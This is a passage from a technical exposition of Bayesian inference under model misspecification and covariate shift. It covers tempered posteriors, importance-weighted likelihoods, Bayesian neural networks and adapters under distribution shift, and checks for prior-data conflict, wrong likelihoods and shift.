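The two-coin model has the same weakness. If the real coin is fair, an equal mixture of the 0.2 and 0.8 coins gives the correct probability for the next toss, although neither coin does alone. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), the published version of the paper, calls misspecification "benign" when no mixture of the model's members gets closer to the truth than θ* does. This is always the case for convex models, which contain every mixture of their members. Otherwise the misspecification is "bad", and hypercompression becomes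 possible. Normal regression is not convex, because a mixture of two normal densities with different means can have two peaks.

Hypercompression can be detected from the data. If the prior and the likelihood were right, the averaged predictions would beat a parameter drawn from the prior by K or more units of log-likelihood with probability at most e⁻ᴷ. In one run, the margin over the best-fitting parameter passed 30 units at around 90 observations, which has a probability below 10⁻¹³ under the analyst's assumptions. The advantage vanished at about 100 observations, roughly when the noisy points begin to outnumber the 50 covariates.

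Raising the likelihood to a small enough power w removes the advantage that mixtures have. Grünwald and van Ommen show that the tempered posterior is then identical to the ordinary posterior of an artificial model that contains the true distribution, at θ*. No mixture can outperform the true distribution, so the posterior concentrates at θ*, though convergence is slower by a factor of about 1/w. They note in their supplementary material that tempering cannot fix a prior with too little mass near θ*, or a θ* that is not the quantity the analyst wants. The sandwich covariance would not have reduced squared error in this experiment, because it leaves the posterior mean unchanged.

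### How far the result reaches

Bochkina argues instead that the priors displace the posterior from θ*. She analyzes a variant in which no points sit at the origin and half the points have twice the noise variance of the rest. Part of her analysis relies on a prior scale of 40 for the noise variance, as printed in the 2017 paper. The 2014 version and the supplement both give 1/40, chosen to match the true variance, so 40 looks like a misprint. With 1/40, that objection no longer applies.

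Her concern about the strong prior on the coefficients is more serious, but Grünwald and van Ommen tested it. They repeated the experiment with other priors, including one with a thousand times the variance, and standard Bayes still failed, with two exceptions. A prior from the regression literature worked until the share of points at the origin increased. Standard Bayes also worked with the noise variance fixed well above the best-fitting one, which rules out the narrow predictions at X = 0.

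They also acknowledge that their experiments, which use finite samples and at most 100 covariates, do not prove that the posterior would fail forever. With finitely many covariates, existing theorems guarantee eventual recovery, so the case for permanent failure rests on how recovery time grows as covariates are added. Grünwald and Langford had already proved permanent failure, but for a more artificial classification problem. They add that standard Bayes is adequate here for anyone who cares only about the log-likelihood of predictions.

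The example is extreme, and anyone who plotted the data would notice the pile of points at the origin. When those points are slightly scattered, the effect remains but is smaller, which makes it harder to spot and less harmful.

The 2014 paper acknowledges that how often anything like this happens in real data needs further study. The one real-data comparison it could cite, a 2013 master's thesis by Jansen, found that standard Bayes did somewhat better than SafeBayes on most datasets, but the thesis tested a hybrid of two SafeBayes versions that also did poorly on the artificial data. The 2017 paper cites later work by de Heide in which SafeBayes did substantially better than standard Bayes on several real datasets. This shows that the problem can occur outside simulations, but a handful of datasets is too few to estimate how common it is.

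## When deployment inputs differ from training inputs

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation from input to output stays the same. A Bayesian model can still predict reliably if its likelihood is correct and the training data determine every parameter that matters for the new inputs. If either condition fails, the posterior can be narrow and far from the truth, or averaging over the posterior can give worse predictions than a single fitted model.

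### Why a correct likelihood survives the shift

For a model that predicts y from x, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the product of p(y | x, θ) over the training points, so it does not include the input density p(x). Where the training inputs fall affects how much the analyst learns about θ, but not which θ is correct.

If a parameter value θ* gives the true distribution of y at every x, it fits best in both training and deployment, even when their inputs differ. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof and credits the original analysis to Hidetoshi Shimodaira. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of θ* from the truth is zero at every input, so the average divergence over any collection of inputs is also zero, the lowest value possible.

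Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, work out how much data this takes. They study the average loss in log-likelihood at deployment from using an estimate instead of θ*. For ordinary maximum likelihood on the training data, the loss is of order

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training and deployment inputs, and Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. When the model is correct, the Fisher information equals H, the curvature of the average log-likelihood. I_S⁻¹ measures how uncertain the parameters remain after training, and I_T measures how much errors in them matter at deployment. Ge and colleagues prove that no other method, even one designed for shift, improves on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

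In a linear regression with unit noise variance and d independent standard normal training inputs, the trace is d + a² if the deployment inputs have the same spread but are centred at distance a from the training mean. With ten inputs and a = 10, it rises from 10 to 110, so reaching the same accuracy takes eleven times as much data. The shift reduces precision but introduces no bias. The result also applies to the posterior mean in large samples, where it is close to the maximum-likelihood estimate.

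The formula requires I_S to be invertible, so the training inputs must carry some information about every parameter. Ge and colleagues assume this, and they argue that it is also reasonable to assume a correct likelihood for modern models, which are large enough to express almost any relation. But a larger model also has more parameters that the training data may leave undetermined, in which case I_S has no inverse.

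### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose y = x² plus noise with a known standard deviation of 0.1, the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the analyst fits a straight line. The best-fitting line, x − 1/6, stays within 1/6 of the curve over the training range, but at x = 2 it predicts 1.83, while the true value is 4.

With a nearly flat prior, the posterior variance of the line's height at x is

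(0.1² / n) × (1 + 12(x − ½)²)

With 10,000 points, the posterior standard deviation at x = 2 is about 0.005, and the true value is more than 400 standard deviations from the prediction. As with the faulty instrument, more data would only narrow the posterior. The standard deviation is five times larger at x = 2 than at the centre of the training range, but that increase reflects only uncertainty about which straight line is right, because the prior gives curves no probability.

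The best-fitting parameter depends on the inputs because the divergence that defines it is an average over them:

| Training inputs | Best-fitting line | Prediction at x = 2 (truth 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | x − 0.17 | 1.83 |
| 0 to 2 | 2x − 0.67 | 3.33 |
| 1 to 2 | 3x − 2.17 | 3.83 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 4x − 3.92 | 4.08 |

### Weighting the likelihood toward the deployment inputs

Shimodaira's remedy, from *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), is to give more weight to the training points that resemble the deployment inputs. The weight, called the importance, is the ratio of the two input densities:

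w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)

In a Bayesian analysis, each observation's likelihood is raised to its own power:

weighted posterior ∝ p(θ) × p(y₁ | x₁, θ)^w(x₁) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, θ)^w(xₙ)

Multiplying the training density by w(x) gives the deployment density, so the weighted average of the log-likelihood over training inputs equals its unweighted average over deployment inputs. As data accumulate, the weighted posterior concentrates on the parameter that best fits the deployment inputs.

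Suppose the training inputs for the curve run from 0 to 2 and the deployment inputs from 1 to 2. The weight is 0 below x = 1 and 2 above it. Weighting changes the fitted line from 2x − 0.67 to 3x − 2.17 and reduces its mean squared distance from the curve over the deployment range from 0.089 to 0.0056.

The method needs a sample of deployment inputs, though not their outcomes, and an estimate of the ratio of the two input densities. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, treat this estimate as one of the main tasks in adapting to covariate shift. They estimate the ratio directly, rather than estimating each density and dividing, because densities are hard to estimate.

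Reweighting also requires the training and deployment inputs to overlap. If training covers 0 to 1 and the model must predict at x = 2, the ratio of deployment to training density is infinite there, and reweighting the training points cannot supply the missing information. Ge and colleagues' theory for the weighted estimator requires this ratio to be bounded.

Even with good overlap, weighting increases variance. If the true relation were a straight line, the unweighted fit on inputs from 0 to 2 would have an average squared error of 2σ²/n over the deployment range, where σ is the noise standard deviation. The weighted fit would have 4σ²/n, because it discards half the data. Ge and colleagues show that when the model is correct, their error bound for the weighted estimator is at least as large as the one for plain maximum likelihood. They also show that when the model is wrong, plain maximum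 likelihood can converge to the wrong answer, and they construct a case in which the weighted estimator is the best available up to a constant factor.

The number of useful observations falls steeply as the shift grows. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as n divided by the average squared importance weight. If the training inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the deployment inputs are normal with mean μ and variance 1, this is n × exp(−μ²). With n = 10,000, that leaves about 3,700 useful observations when μ = 1, 183 when μ = 2 and one when μ = 3.

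The weighted posterior also has the wrong width. In the straight-line example, each point above x = 1 counts twice, so the posterior variance is half the variance of the estimate, and a 95% interval has only about 83% coverage even if the line is correct. The sandwich covariance, which includes the squared weights through J, corrects the width.

### Weights that training data never test

Neural networks are flexible enough that the wrong-likelihood problem may be mild, but training leaves many of their weights undetermined. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) show in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that this can make a Bayesian neural network less accurate than an ordinary one when the inputs shift. They sample the Bayesian network's weights from something close to the exact posterior, using a slow simulation method called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They compare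 it with a single network at the maximum a posteriori (MAP) setting, the weights with the highest posterior density. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights approximates this setting.

On ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the Bayesian version of a 20-layer network was over five percentage points more accurate than the MAP network. On heavily pixelated copies of the same images, the Bayesian network was 44% accurate and the MAP network was 69% accurate.

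Their explanation starts from dead pixels. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the pixels near the border are black in every training image and have the value 0. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by 0, so the likelihood is the same for every value of the weight. If the prior on that weight is independent of the others, the posterior factorises:

p(all weights | data) = p(other weights | data) × p(dead weight)

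If a border pixel is 0 in every training image, the weight attached to it keeps its prior distribution, as do directions in a linear model that the training inputs don't cover. When a test image has noise in the border, the network multiplies that noise by a random draw from the prior. The MAP network avoids this problem because the data don't affect the weight, so it goes to 0, where the prior density peaks.

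In a linear model, the random weights cancel out in the average over the posterior. If a dead weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and its pixel takes the value c, the weight's contribution has mean 0 and standard deviation cs. The average prediction stays the same and the interval widens, which is what an analyst would want. Neural networks, however, pass their sums through nonlinear functions, so the noise changes the average prediction as well as its spread. For example, the common ReLU function replaces negative values with 0, so applying it to that contribution alone gives an average output of cs/√(2π), or about 0.4cs.

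Izmailov and colleagues prove the same result for any linear dependence among the inputs. If some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data, the matching combination of first-layer weights and biases keeps its prior distribution. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, the dependence has to hold across all image patches of the filter's size. To test this, they added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The Bayesian network lost accuracy, while the MAP network lost almost none. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both networks similarly.

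This also explains why cruder approximations to the posterior often do better under shift. Mean-field variational inference fits an independent normal distribution to each weight, so it cannot represent a distribution that is wide only along one particular combination of weights. Deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, are averages of approximate MAP solutions and share their robustness. The accuracies below are for a small fully connected network on MNIST:

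| Test images | MAP | Mean-field | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Increased brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

The closest approximation to the exact posterior performs much worse under noise and brightness corruptions, but not under every corruption. Better computation does not remove the gap, so the prior is a likely cause.

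The Bayesian network may have reason to be unsure about images with a lit border, since it saw none in training, but Izmailov and colleagues argue that it should not be almost totally uncertain, because the corrupted images are still easy to recognise. Their other results are mixed. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian networks had better average log-likelihood and calibration than the MAP network, but did much worse than deep ensembles when corruption was heavy. For the strongest pixelation and for impulse noise, they did worse than even the MAP network on both measures.

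A very small training set has the same effect, because a few images leave many directions without data. With 50 training digits, the MAP network was 66.4% accurate and the Bayesian network was 53.4% accurate. With 1,000 digits, both were about 90% accurate.

### Narrower priors and cold posteriors

If untested weights keep their prior, a better prior for them should help. Izmailov and colleagues propose a normal prior for the first-layer weights with covariance

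αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. In a direction where the training inputs vary a lot, the prior is wide. In a direction where they do not vary, its variance is only ε, so the weights stay near 0, much as in the MAP network. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

The new prior improved accuracy on most corruptions for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10, and the Bayesian network often matched deep ensembles. The prior did little on its own for a convolutional network on MNIST, so a second prior was added to limit the sum of each filter's weights. A corruption that brightens a whole patch acts through that sum. Neither prior fully solves the problem. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian network still did worse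 than the MAP network.

A low-variance prior also does not protect against a misleading pattern that varies strongly in training. Izmailov and colleagues used a version of MNIST in which ten added pixels reveal the label during training but not at test time. A fully connected Bayesian network had 90.8% accuracy with the ordinary prior and 87.0% with the low-variance prior, which allows large weights on the added pixels because they create large variation in the training inputs.

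They also tested cold posteriors, which raise the product of prior and likelihood to a power above one. A power of 100 reduces the standard deviation of a weight that the training data don't constrain from 0.1 to 0.01, so noise in a dead pixel should do less harm. Accuracy under noise did improve. On MNIST, however, accuracy fell on brightened and striped images, and the average gain across corruptions was not significant. On CIFAR-10 the average gain was marginal, and accuracy on ordinary images fell.

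Tempering only the likelihood could not have helped in these directions, because the likelihood is flat there and stays flat when raised to any power.

### A prior that depends on the new input

In ordinary Bayesian inference the distribution over the weights is the same whatever input the model must predict for next. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, change this by letting the prior depend on the new input x* as well as the training inputs. For an outcome that is either 0 or 1, their prior is proportional to the product, over all training inputs and x*, of

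p(0 | x, θ) × p(1 | x, θ)

This is equivalent to adding imaginary data in which every input, including the new one, appears once with each label. The product of the two label probabilities is 0.25 when both are one half, and 0.0099 when one is 0.99. Weights that produce a 99% prediction at x* therefore get about 25 times less prior density from this factor than weights that predict one half. If x* lies in a direction the training data don't cover, no real label counteracts this pull toward one half.

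The imaginary labels also act on the training inputs, where they can be too strong. For a single real observation with label 1, the product of the real and imaginary label likelihoods is p² × (1 − p), where p is the probability of label 1. This product peaks at p = 2/3. In their experiments, Slavutsky and Blei give a small weight, between 0.001 and 0.01, to the term that ties the fitted distribution to the prior.

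Computing a separate posterior for every new input would be too slow, so Slavutsky and Blei train a network to produce it. A pretrained network first converts the inputs into features. A second network takes the features of the new input x* and the average features of the training set, and outputs a mean and variance for each weight in the final layer. Training the second network requires examples of shifted inputs, which the analyst usually lacks, so they create them by drawing many small random samples, of 20 or 50 points, from the training data. These samples differ from the full dataset by chance, and the training objective penalises uneven performance across them.

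A proof shows that, with enough samples, at least one will resemble the deployment distribution. It divides the input space into bins and assumes that deployment inputs fall only in bins that contain training data, with an extension for small departures. It therefore doesn't cover inputs far from the training data, such as x = 2 after training on 0 to 1. The number of samples required also grows very quickly as the desired match gets closer.

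Slavutsky and Blei compare their method with three others that estimate uncertainty from the distance to the training data. In a simulated regression, the training inputs ran from 0 to 0.5 and the test inputs from 0 to 1. Their method had a root mean squared error of 0.068, against 0.081, 0.110 and 0.488 for the alternatives. In a simulated classification problem, the training data left out the middle of the input range. Their method had a calibration error of 0.011, against 0.018 to 0.099 for the alternatives, and its 90% accuracy matched the best of them.

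On corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on face photographs with a changed mix of attributes, the method was the most accurate of the four compared. On three regression datasets, its error was the lowest or close to the lowest. These real-data results measure accuracy rather than calibration, so the evidence for better uncertainty comes mainly from the simulations. The comparison also leaves out deep ensembles.

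### Tests on naturally shifted data

Artificial corruption isolates one change at a time, but real deployment inputs often differ from training inputs in several ways at once. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify sleep stages from recordings of ordinary laboratory mice, then tested them on five shifted groups drawn from narcoleptic mice, mice from other laboratories and rats. They compared nine approximate Bayesian methods on two network designs.

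The table gives results for one design, U-Sleep. Macro F1 averages a standard accuracy score over the three sleep stages. The Brier score is the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, so lower is better. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights visited late in training, and MultiSWAG combines several such fits from separate training runs. Temperature scaling divides the trained network's raw outputs by a single fitted constant and, unlike tempering, does not change the posterior.

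| Method | Macro F1, familiar mice | Macro F1, shifted groups | Brier score, shifted groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 89.7 | 76.0 | 24.2 |
| MAP with temperature scaling | 89.7 | 76.0 | 23.9 |
| Laplace approximation, last layer only | 89.7 | 76.0 | 24.2 |
| SWAG | 91.7 | 79.2 | 19.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.7 | 82.1 | 16.2 |
| MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 82.5 | 16.5 |

Averaging helps much more on the shifted groups than on familiar mice. Methods that combine separate training runs do best, while a Laplace approximation, a normal distribution around the MAP weights, does not help when it covers only the last layer. This fits the account by Izmailov and colleagues, since an ensemble averages networks whose untested weights are all close to 0. The sleep study did not test that account directly, because it did not include Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

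With the other network design, the deep ensemble raised macro F1 on the shifted groups only from 77.1 to 79.7, about the same score as an older program for scoring rodent sleep. The shifted groups are small, with 4 to 28 recordings each.

Better probabilities helped more with some tasks than with others. With U-Sleep, the best methods were better at flagging recordings from shifted groups and at choosing which predictions to leave to an expert, but no method consistently improved detection of cases where two human scorers disagreed.

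Small differences in such comparisons deserve caution. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, trained six methods on 50 random subsets at each of several training sizes and estimated the probability that one method is truly better than another. On simulated data, the estimated probability that Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions while randomly switching off units, beats a deep ensemble rose from 0.014 with 30 training points to 1.000 with 50. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, the same probability fell from 1.000 with 50 points to 0.019 with 200. On a concrete-strength dataset, the ranking was still uncertain with 500 points.

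A companion paper by the same group, *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), measures how misleading a single training run can be. In the worst case, a MAP network on a bicycle-rental dataset, a single run had a 5.9% chance of falling within 10% of the average over repeated runs. Both papers undermine any general ranking of methods based on one dataset, one training size or one run, but they do not overturn the sleep results, because they study regression with small training sets and do not test shifted data. Sørensen and colleagues used five runs for most methods, and their MAP score of 76.0 has a 95% interval of plus or minus 4.4 points.

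### Large pretrained models

A posterior over all the weights of a large language model is infeasible to compute, so recent methods keep the pretrained weights fixed and put a distribution over a small set of added weights. These usually form a low-rank adapter, a pair of thin matrices that are trained on new data and whose product is added to a pretrained weight matrix.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) trains such an adapter on one set of science questions and tests it on similar questions and more distant subjects. A Laplace approximation, added after training, had the best calibration on the original dataset and under the small shifts. Its calibration worsened under the large shifts, where the method that learned a distribution during training had the lowest calibration error in three of four subjects (computer science, law and health, but not engineering). The method that learned a distribution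 during training also had the best accuracy on five of the six shifted datasets.

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, argue that this kind of test reveals little about adaptation, because scores on these question sets depend mostly on what the model learned in pretraining and barely change with fine-tuning. On one set, accuracy rose from 91.2% to 91.8%. On the science questions that *Bayesian-LoRA* uses for training, temperature scaling was about as good as the Bayesian adapters for models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

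They therefore built tests in which fine-tuning matters more. In one, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model that accepts images to answer questions about radiology scans, then tested it on scans with increasing amounts of added noise. Accuracy fell for every method. At the highest noise level, ordinary adapters remained confident in their wrong answers, while most Bayesian adapters were much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive, although it had only a small effect in the sleep study.

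The Bayesian adapters had their clearest advantage with small training sets. On a commonsense reasoning task, they gave better uncertainty estimates than ordinary adapters, but all the methods converged as the training sets grew. Most of the Bayesian methods needed about ten passes through the model for each prediction, while temperature scaling needs one. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that an analyst who only wants calibrated probabilities is probably better off collecting a validation set and using temperature scaling.

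## Checks that detect conflict, a wrong likelihood and shift

A posterior can be narrow even when the prior conflicts with the data, the likelihood is wrong or the inputs have changed, so the analyst has to check for each problem separately. Evans and Moshonov argue for checking the likelihood before the prior. If no parameter value fits the data, changing the prior will not help, and a surprising result may have nothing to do with the prior.

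### Splitting the joint distribution

Their argument rests on a minimal sufficient statistic T, the shortest summary of the data that keeps all the information about θ. For normal data with known variance, T is the sample mean. The joint distribution of parameter and data then splits into three factors:

p(θ, y) = p(y | T) × p(T) × p(θ | T)

The first factor is the distribution of the data given T. It involves neither θ nor the prior, so data that are surprising under it suggest that the likelihood is wrong. The second is the prior predictive distribution of T, which the analyst uses to check the prior. The third is the posterior, which is worth using only after the first two checks.

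In the normal example with unit variance, the first factor describes the scatter of the observations around their mean. With 100 observations, the sum of squared deviations should be about 99, with a standard deviation of 14. If the observations have a standard deviation of 2 instead, as in the earlier variance example, the sum will be near 396, and the analyst can reject the likelihood whatever the prior is.

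Wang, Evans and Nott (2025) discuss a smaller case in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, with a Poisson model for the five counts 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. A Poisson distribution has equal mean and variance, but the sample mean is 1 and the sample variance is 5. The total, T, is 5, and given that total, each event is equally likely to fall in any of the five positions. All five land in the same position with probability 5 × (1/5)⁵, or 0.0016, for every θ and every prior.

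Evans and Moshonov point out that a likelihood check on a large dataset can fail because of a departure from the model too small to matter for the application.

### The posterior predictive check

In complicated models the first factor is usually out of reach, and most analysts use a posterior predictive check instead. It has five steps:

1. Choose a discrepancy, a number that measures some feature of a dataset, such as its variance.
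2. Draw a parameter value from the posterior.
3. Simulate a dataset of the same size from the likelihood at that value.
4. Compute the discrepancy of the simulated dataset.
5. Repeat many times and record how often the simulated discrepancy is at least as large as the real one.

The resulting proportion is the posterior predictive p-value. For the five counts, with the variance as the discrepancy and a flat prior on θ, it is about 0.015, roughly nine times the exact figure. The posterior allows values of θ well above 1, and these produce simulated datasets with larger totals and variances.

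The check also uses the data twice, first to fit the posterior and then to test it. Suppose the discrepancy in the normal example is the sample mean and the prior is very wide. The posterior is centred on the observed mean, so the simulated means are too, and the p-value is 0.5 for every dataset. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) describes the general pattern, in which the p-values tend to stay away from 0 and 1 and the check therefore misses wrong models.

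One remedy is to fit the posterior on part of the data and test it on the rest. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) describes this as a prior predictive check in which the posterior from the first part serves as the prior for the second. According to *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026), the holdout check is calibrated under standard conditions, meaning its p-values are uniformly distributed when the model is correct.

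Splitting the data cannot make up for a poor discrepancy. In the earlier example, a unit-variance model is fitted to 100 observations with a standard deviation of 2. With the sample mean as the discrepancy, the ordinary check never detects the error, and a check that fits one half of the data and tests the other detects it at the 5% level in about 33% of datasets. With the scatter around the mean as the discrepancy, even the ordinary check detects the error almost every time. The distribution of the scatter does not depend on θ, so using the data twice does not harm this check.

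### Checking the prior

In 1980, the statistician George Box proposed comparing the whole dataset with its prior predictive distribution. Box's p-value is the probability, under that distribution, of data with a density no higher than that of the observed data. It tests the prior and the likelihood together, so analysts can't tell from a small value which is wrong. The 100 overdispersed observations would fail Box's check even if they were centred exactly on the prior mean.

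Evans and Moshonov apply the same calculation to T alone. They prove that, given T, the rest of the data has a distribution that does not depend on the prior, so it contains no information about a conflict. For n normal observations with unit variance, a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, the p-value is

p = 2 × [1 − Φ(|ȳ| / √(1 + 1/n))]

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A single observation of 10 lies 10/√2, or 7.07, standard deviations from the prior mean, which gives p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹². An observation of 1 gives p = 0.48. The two posteriors have the same width, but the p-values differ by eleven orders of magnitude.

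The check can also show which part of a prior conflicts with the data. In one of Evans and Moshonov's examples, 20 observations come from a standard normal distribution, but the prior for the mean is centred on 50. The p-value is 0.002 for the sample mean and 0.48 for the sample variance, so the conflict is in the location of the data, not their spread.

It has two awkward properties. The first is that the p-value depends on the sampling plan, although the posterior does not. Suppose an analyst with a uniform prior on a success probability sees 1 success in 100 trials. The p-value is 1 if the plan was to run 100 trials, and 0.01 if the plan was to continue until the first success. Evans and Moshonov defend the difference by arguing that the second plan presupposes a success probability above zero, so a uniform prior puts too much weight near zero.

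The second is that the p-value depends on how the analyst writes T. The sample mean and its exponential contain the same information, but their densities have different shapes. In the normal example, a single observation of 2.5 gives a p-value of 0.077 if T is the observation and 0.039 if T is its exponential. For an observation of −2.5, the p-values are 0.077 and 0.89.

Nott, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict Using Prior-to-Posterior Divergences*, remove this second problem by measuring how far the data move the analyst's beliefs. Their discrepancy is a divergence between posterior and prior, for example

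KL(y) = E[log p(θ | y) − log p(θ)]

where E is the average over the posterior. The p-value is the share of datasets simulated from the prior predictive distribution that produce a divergence at least as large. In the normal example, an observation of 10 produces a divergence of 12.6 nats, an observation of 1 produces 0.22, and the average under the prior predictive distribution is 0.35.

The divergence does not depend on how the analyst expresses T or the parameter. The analyst also does not need to identify T, because the posterior depends on the data only through T. In the normal example, the divergence check gives exactly the same p-values as Evans and Moshonov's check, so its advantages appear only in more complicated models.

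Neither check is very sensitive when data are scarce. Nott and colleagues derive a formula for how often the p-value falls below 0.05 when the prior is centred in the wrong place. If the centre is off by three prior standard deviations, the formula gives 56% with one observation and 82% with ten.

### Power-scaling

The checks above show whether a conflict exists. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, ask whether the posterior depends on it. Their method raises the prior to a power α close to 1, leaves the likelihood alone and measures how much the posterior changes. It then does the same to the likelihood. (Tempering uses the same operation as a remedy.) The pattern of the two sensitivities suggests a diagnosis:

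| Posterior responds to the prior's power | Posterior responds to the likelihood's power | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The data dominate |
| Yes | Yes | Possible prior-data conflict |
| Yes | No | The data say little compared with the prior |

The analyst does not have to refit the model. Most Bayesian software represents the posterior by a few thousand random draws, and importance sampling reweights these draws to imitate the altered posterior. When the prior is raised to the power α, a draw θ gets the weight

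p(θ)^α × p(y | θ) / [p(θ) × p(y | θ)] = p(θ)^(α − 1)

For the likelihood, the weight is p(y | θ)^(α − 1). The software has already calculated both densities. A few very large weights can make such estimates unreliable, so Kallioinen and colleagues smooth the largest weights and warn when the smoothing fails.

Kallioinen and colleagues measure the change in the posterior as a distance between its cumulative distributions before and after scaling, per doubling of α, and suggest treating 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal posterior, a value of 0.05 corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations in the mean, or a change of about 30% in the standard deviation, when α doubles. They present the threshold as a guide that the analyst may adjust.

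The table below applies three checks to the normal example when the observations average 10. The last column gives the rate at which the posterior mean moves, in posterior standard deviations per doubling of the prior's power.

| Observations | Prior predictive p-value | Posterior predictive p-value (sample mean) | Power-scaling shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.00004 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.037 | 1.90 |
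| 100 | 2.5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | 0.82 | 0.22 |

As data accumulate, the prior predictive p-value settles at a tiny value. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* explains that in large samples it measures how far out in the tails of the prior the true value lies, which more data do not change. The power-scaling shift falls below 0.3 after about 530 observations, when the prior has little influence on the posterior. An analyst needs the p-value to find out whether the expert who supplied the prior was wrong. The power-scaling shift is the one to use if the analyst only wants a reliable posterior.

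Kallioinen and colleagues test the method on a regression that predicts body fat from 13 measurements, with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on every coefficient. The marginal posteriors look reasonable, but the wrist coefficient has a prior sensitivity of 0.12 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.09. This happens because wrist circumference has a variance of 0.83 and abdomen circumference a variance of 103, so the same prior is much more restrictive for the wrist coefficient. Rescaling the priors to the data lowers the wrist coefficient's prior sensitivity to 0.00 and moves its posterior mean from −1.45 to −1.86.

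In a second example, six measurements perfectly separate 100 genuine banknotes from 100 counterfeits, which leaves the size of the coefficients poorly determined. All six coefficients were sensitive to the prior, and four had low likelihood sensitivity, as expected. The other two met the criteria for a conflict, although separation was enough to explain this result, so the conflict label is better treated as a reason to investigate.

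Power-scaling widens or narrows a normal prior but cannot move its centre, and it has no effect on a uniform prior. In a hierarchical model, the analyst should scale only the top layer, because scaling a lower layer too would affect the same parameters twice. Power-scaling also makes only small, local changes. In a study of children's ear infections, an unreasonable prior on one parameter triggered a warning for that parameter but not for the treatment effects, even though it altered them too.

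A very strong prior can also hide a conflict. If the prior standard deviation in the normal example is 0.01, an observation of 10 moves the posterior mean to only 0.001. Doubling the power of the likelihood then shifts the mean by about 0.1 posterior standard deviations, so we would diagnose weak data. The prior predictive p-value, 1.5 × 10⁻²³, still reveals the conflict.

### Detecting shift

All these checks use data that the analyst already has. To detect covariate shift, the analyst needs a sample of deployment inputs but no outcomes. A classifier two-sample test works as follows:

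1. Mix equal numbers of training and deployment inputs and label each by its origin.
2. Train a classifier on half of the mixture to predict the origin.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half.

If the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, a classifier trained to tell them apart can only guess, and its number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with probability one half. With 1,000 held-out inputs, its accuracy would then exceed 52.6% about 5% of the time. Suppose instead that the training inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the deployment inputs have the same variance but mean a. The best possible accuracy is Φ(a/2), which is 54% for a = 0.2 and 69% for a = 1. The same classifier can supply the importance weights for a weighted likelihood. If it gives an input probability q of coming from deployment, q/(1 − q) estimates the ratio of the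 deployment density to the training density at that input.

The test can also detect label shift. In the earlier outbreak example, the share of people with the symptom rises from 10.7% to 24% as the infection spreads, so a classifier that uses only the symptom can reach 57% accuracy. But the test cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift, and it cannot detect concept drift if the inputs keep their old distribution. A significant result may also reflect a harmless shift if the likelihood is correct and the training data determine the parameters.

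Detecting concept drift requires new outcomes. The usual approach is to record the log of the probability density the model gave each outcome before it arrived, and to track the average over recent cases. This is a holdout predictive check in which the held-out data come from deployment.

The posterior after 99 observations has mean 1 and variance 0.01. If nothing changes, the log scores of new cases average −1.42, with a standard deviation of 0.71. If the true mean moves to 2, the average falls to −1.91. Over 25 new cases, the standard deviation of the average is 0.14, so the drop is about 3.5 standard deviations. A window of five cases would reflect the shift sooner, but its average would have a standard deviation of 0.32, so the same drop could easily be chance.

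Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. An analyst who tests 20 separate windows at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one alarm even if nothing has changed. Labels can also arrive late, and the score then reflects older data. A classifier test on the inputs gives an earlier but less specific warning.

### Directions that training data never test

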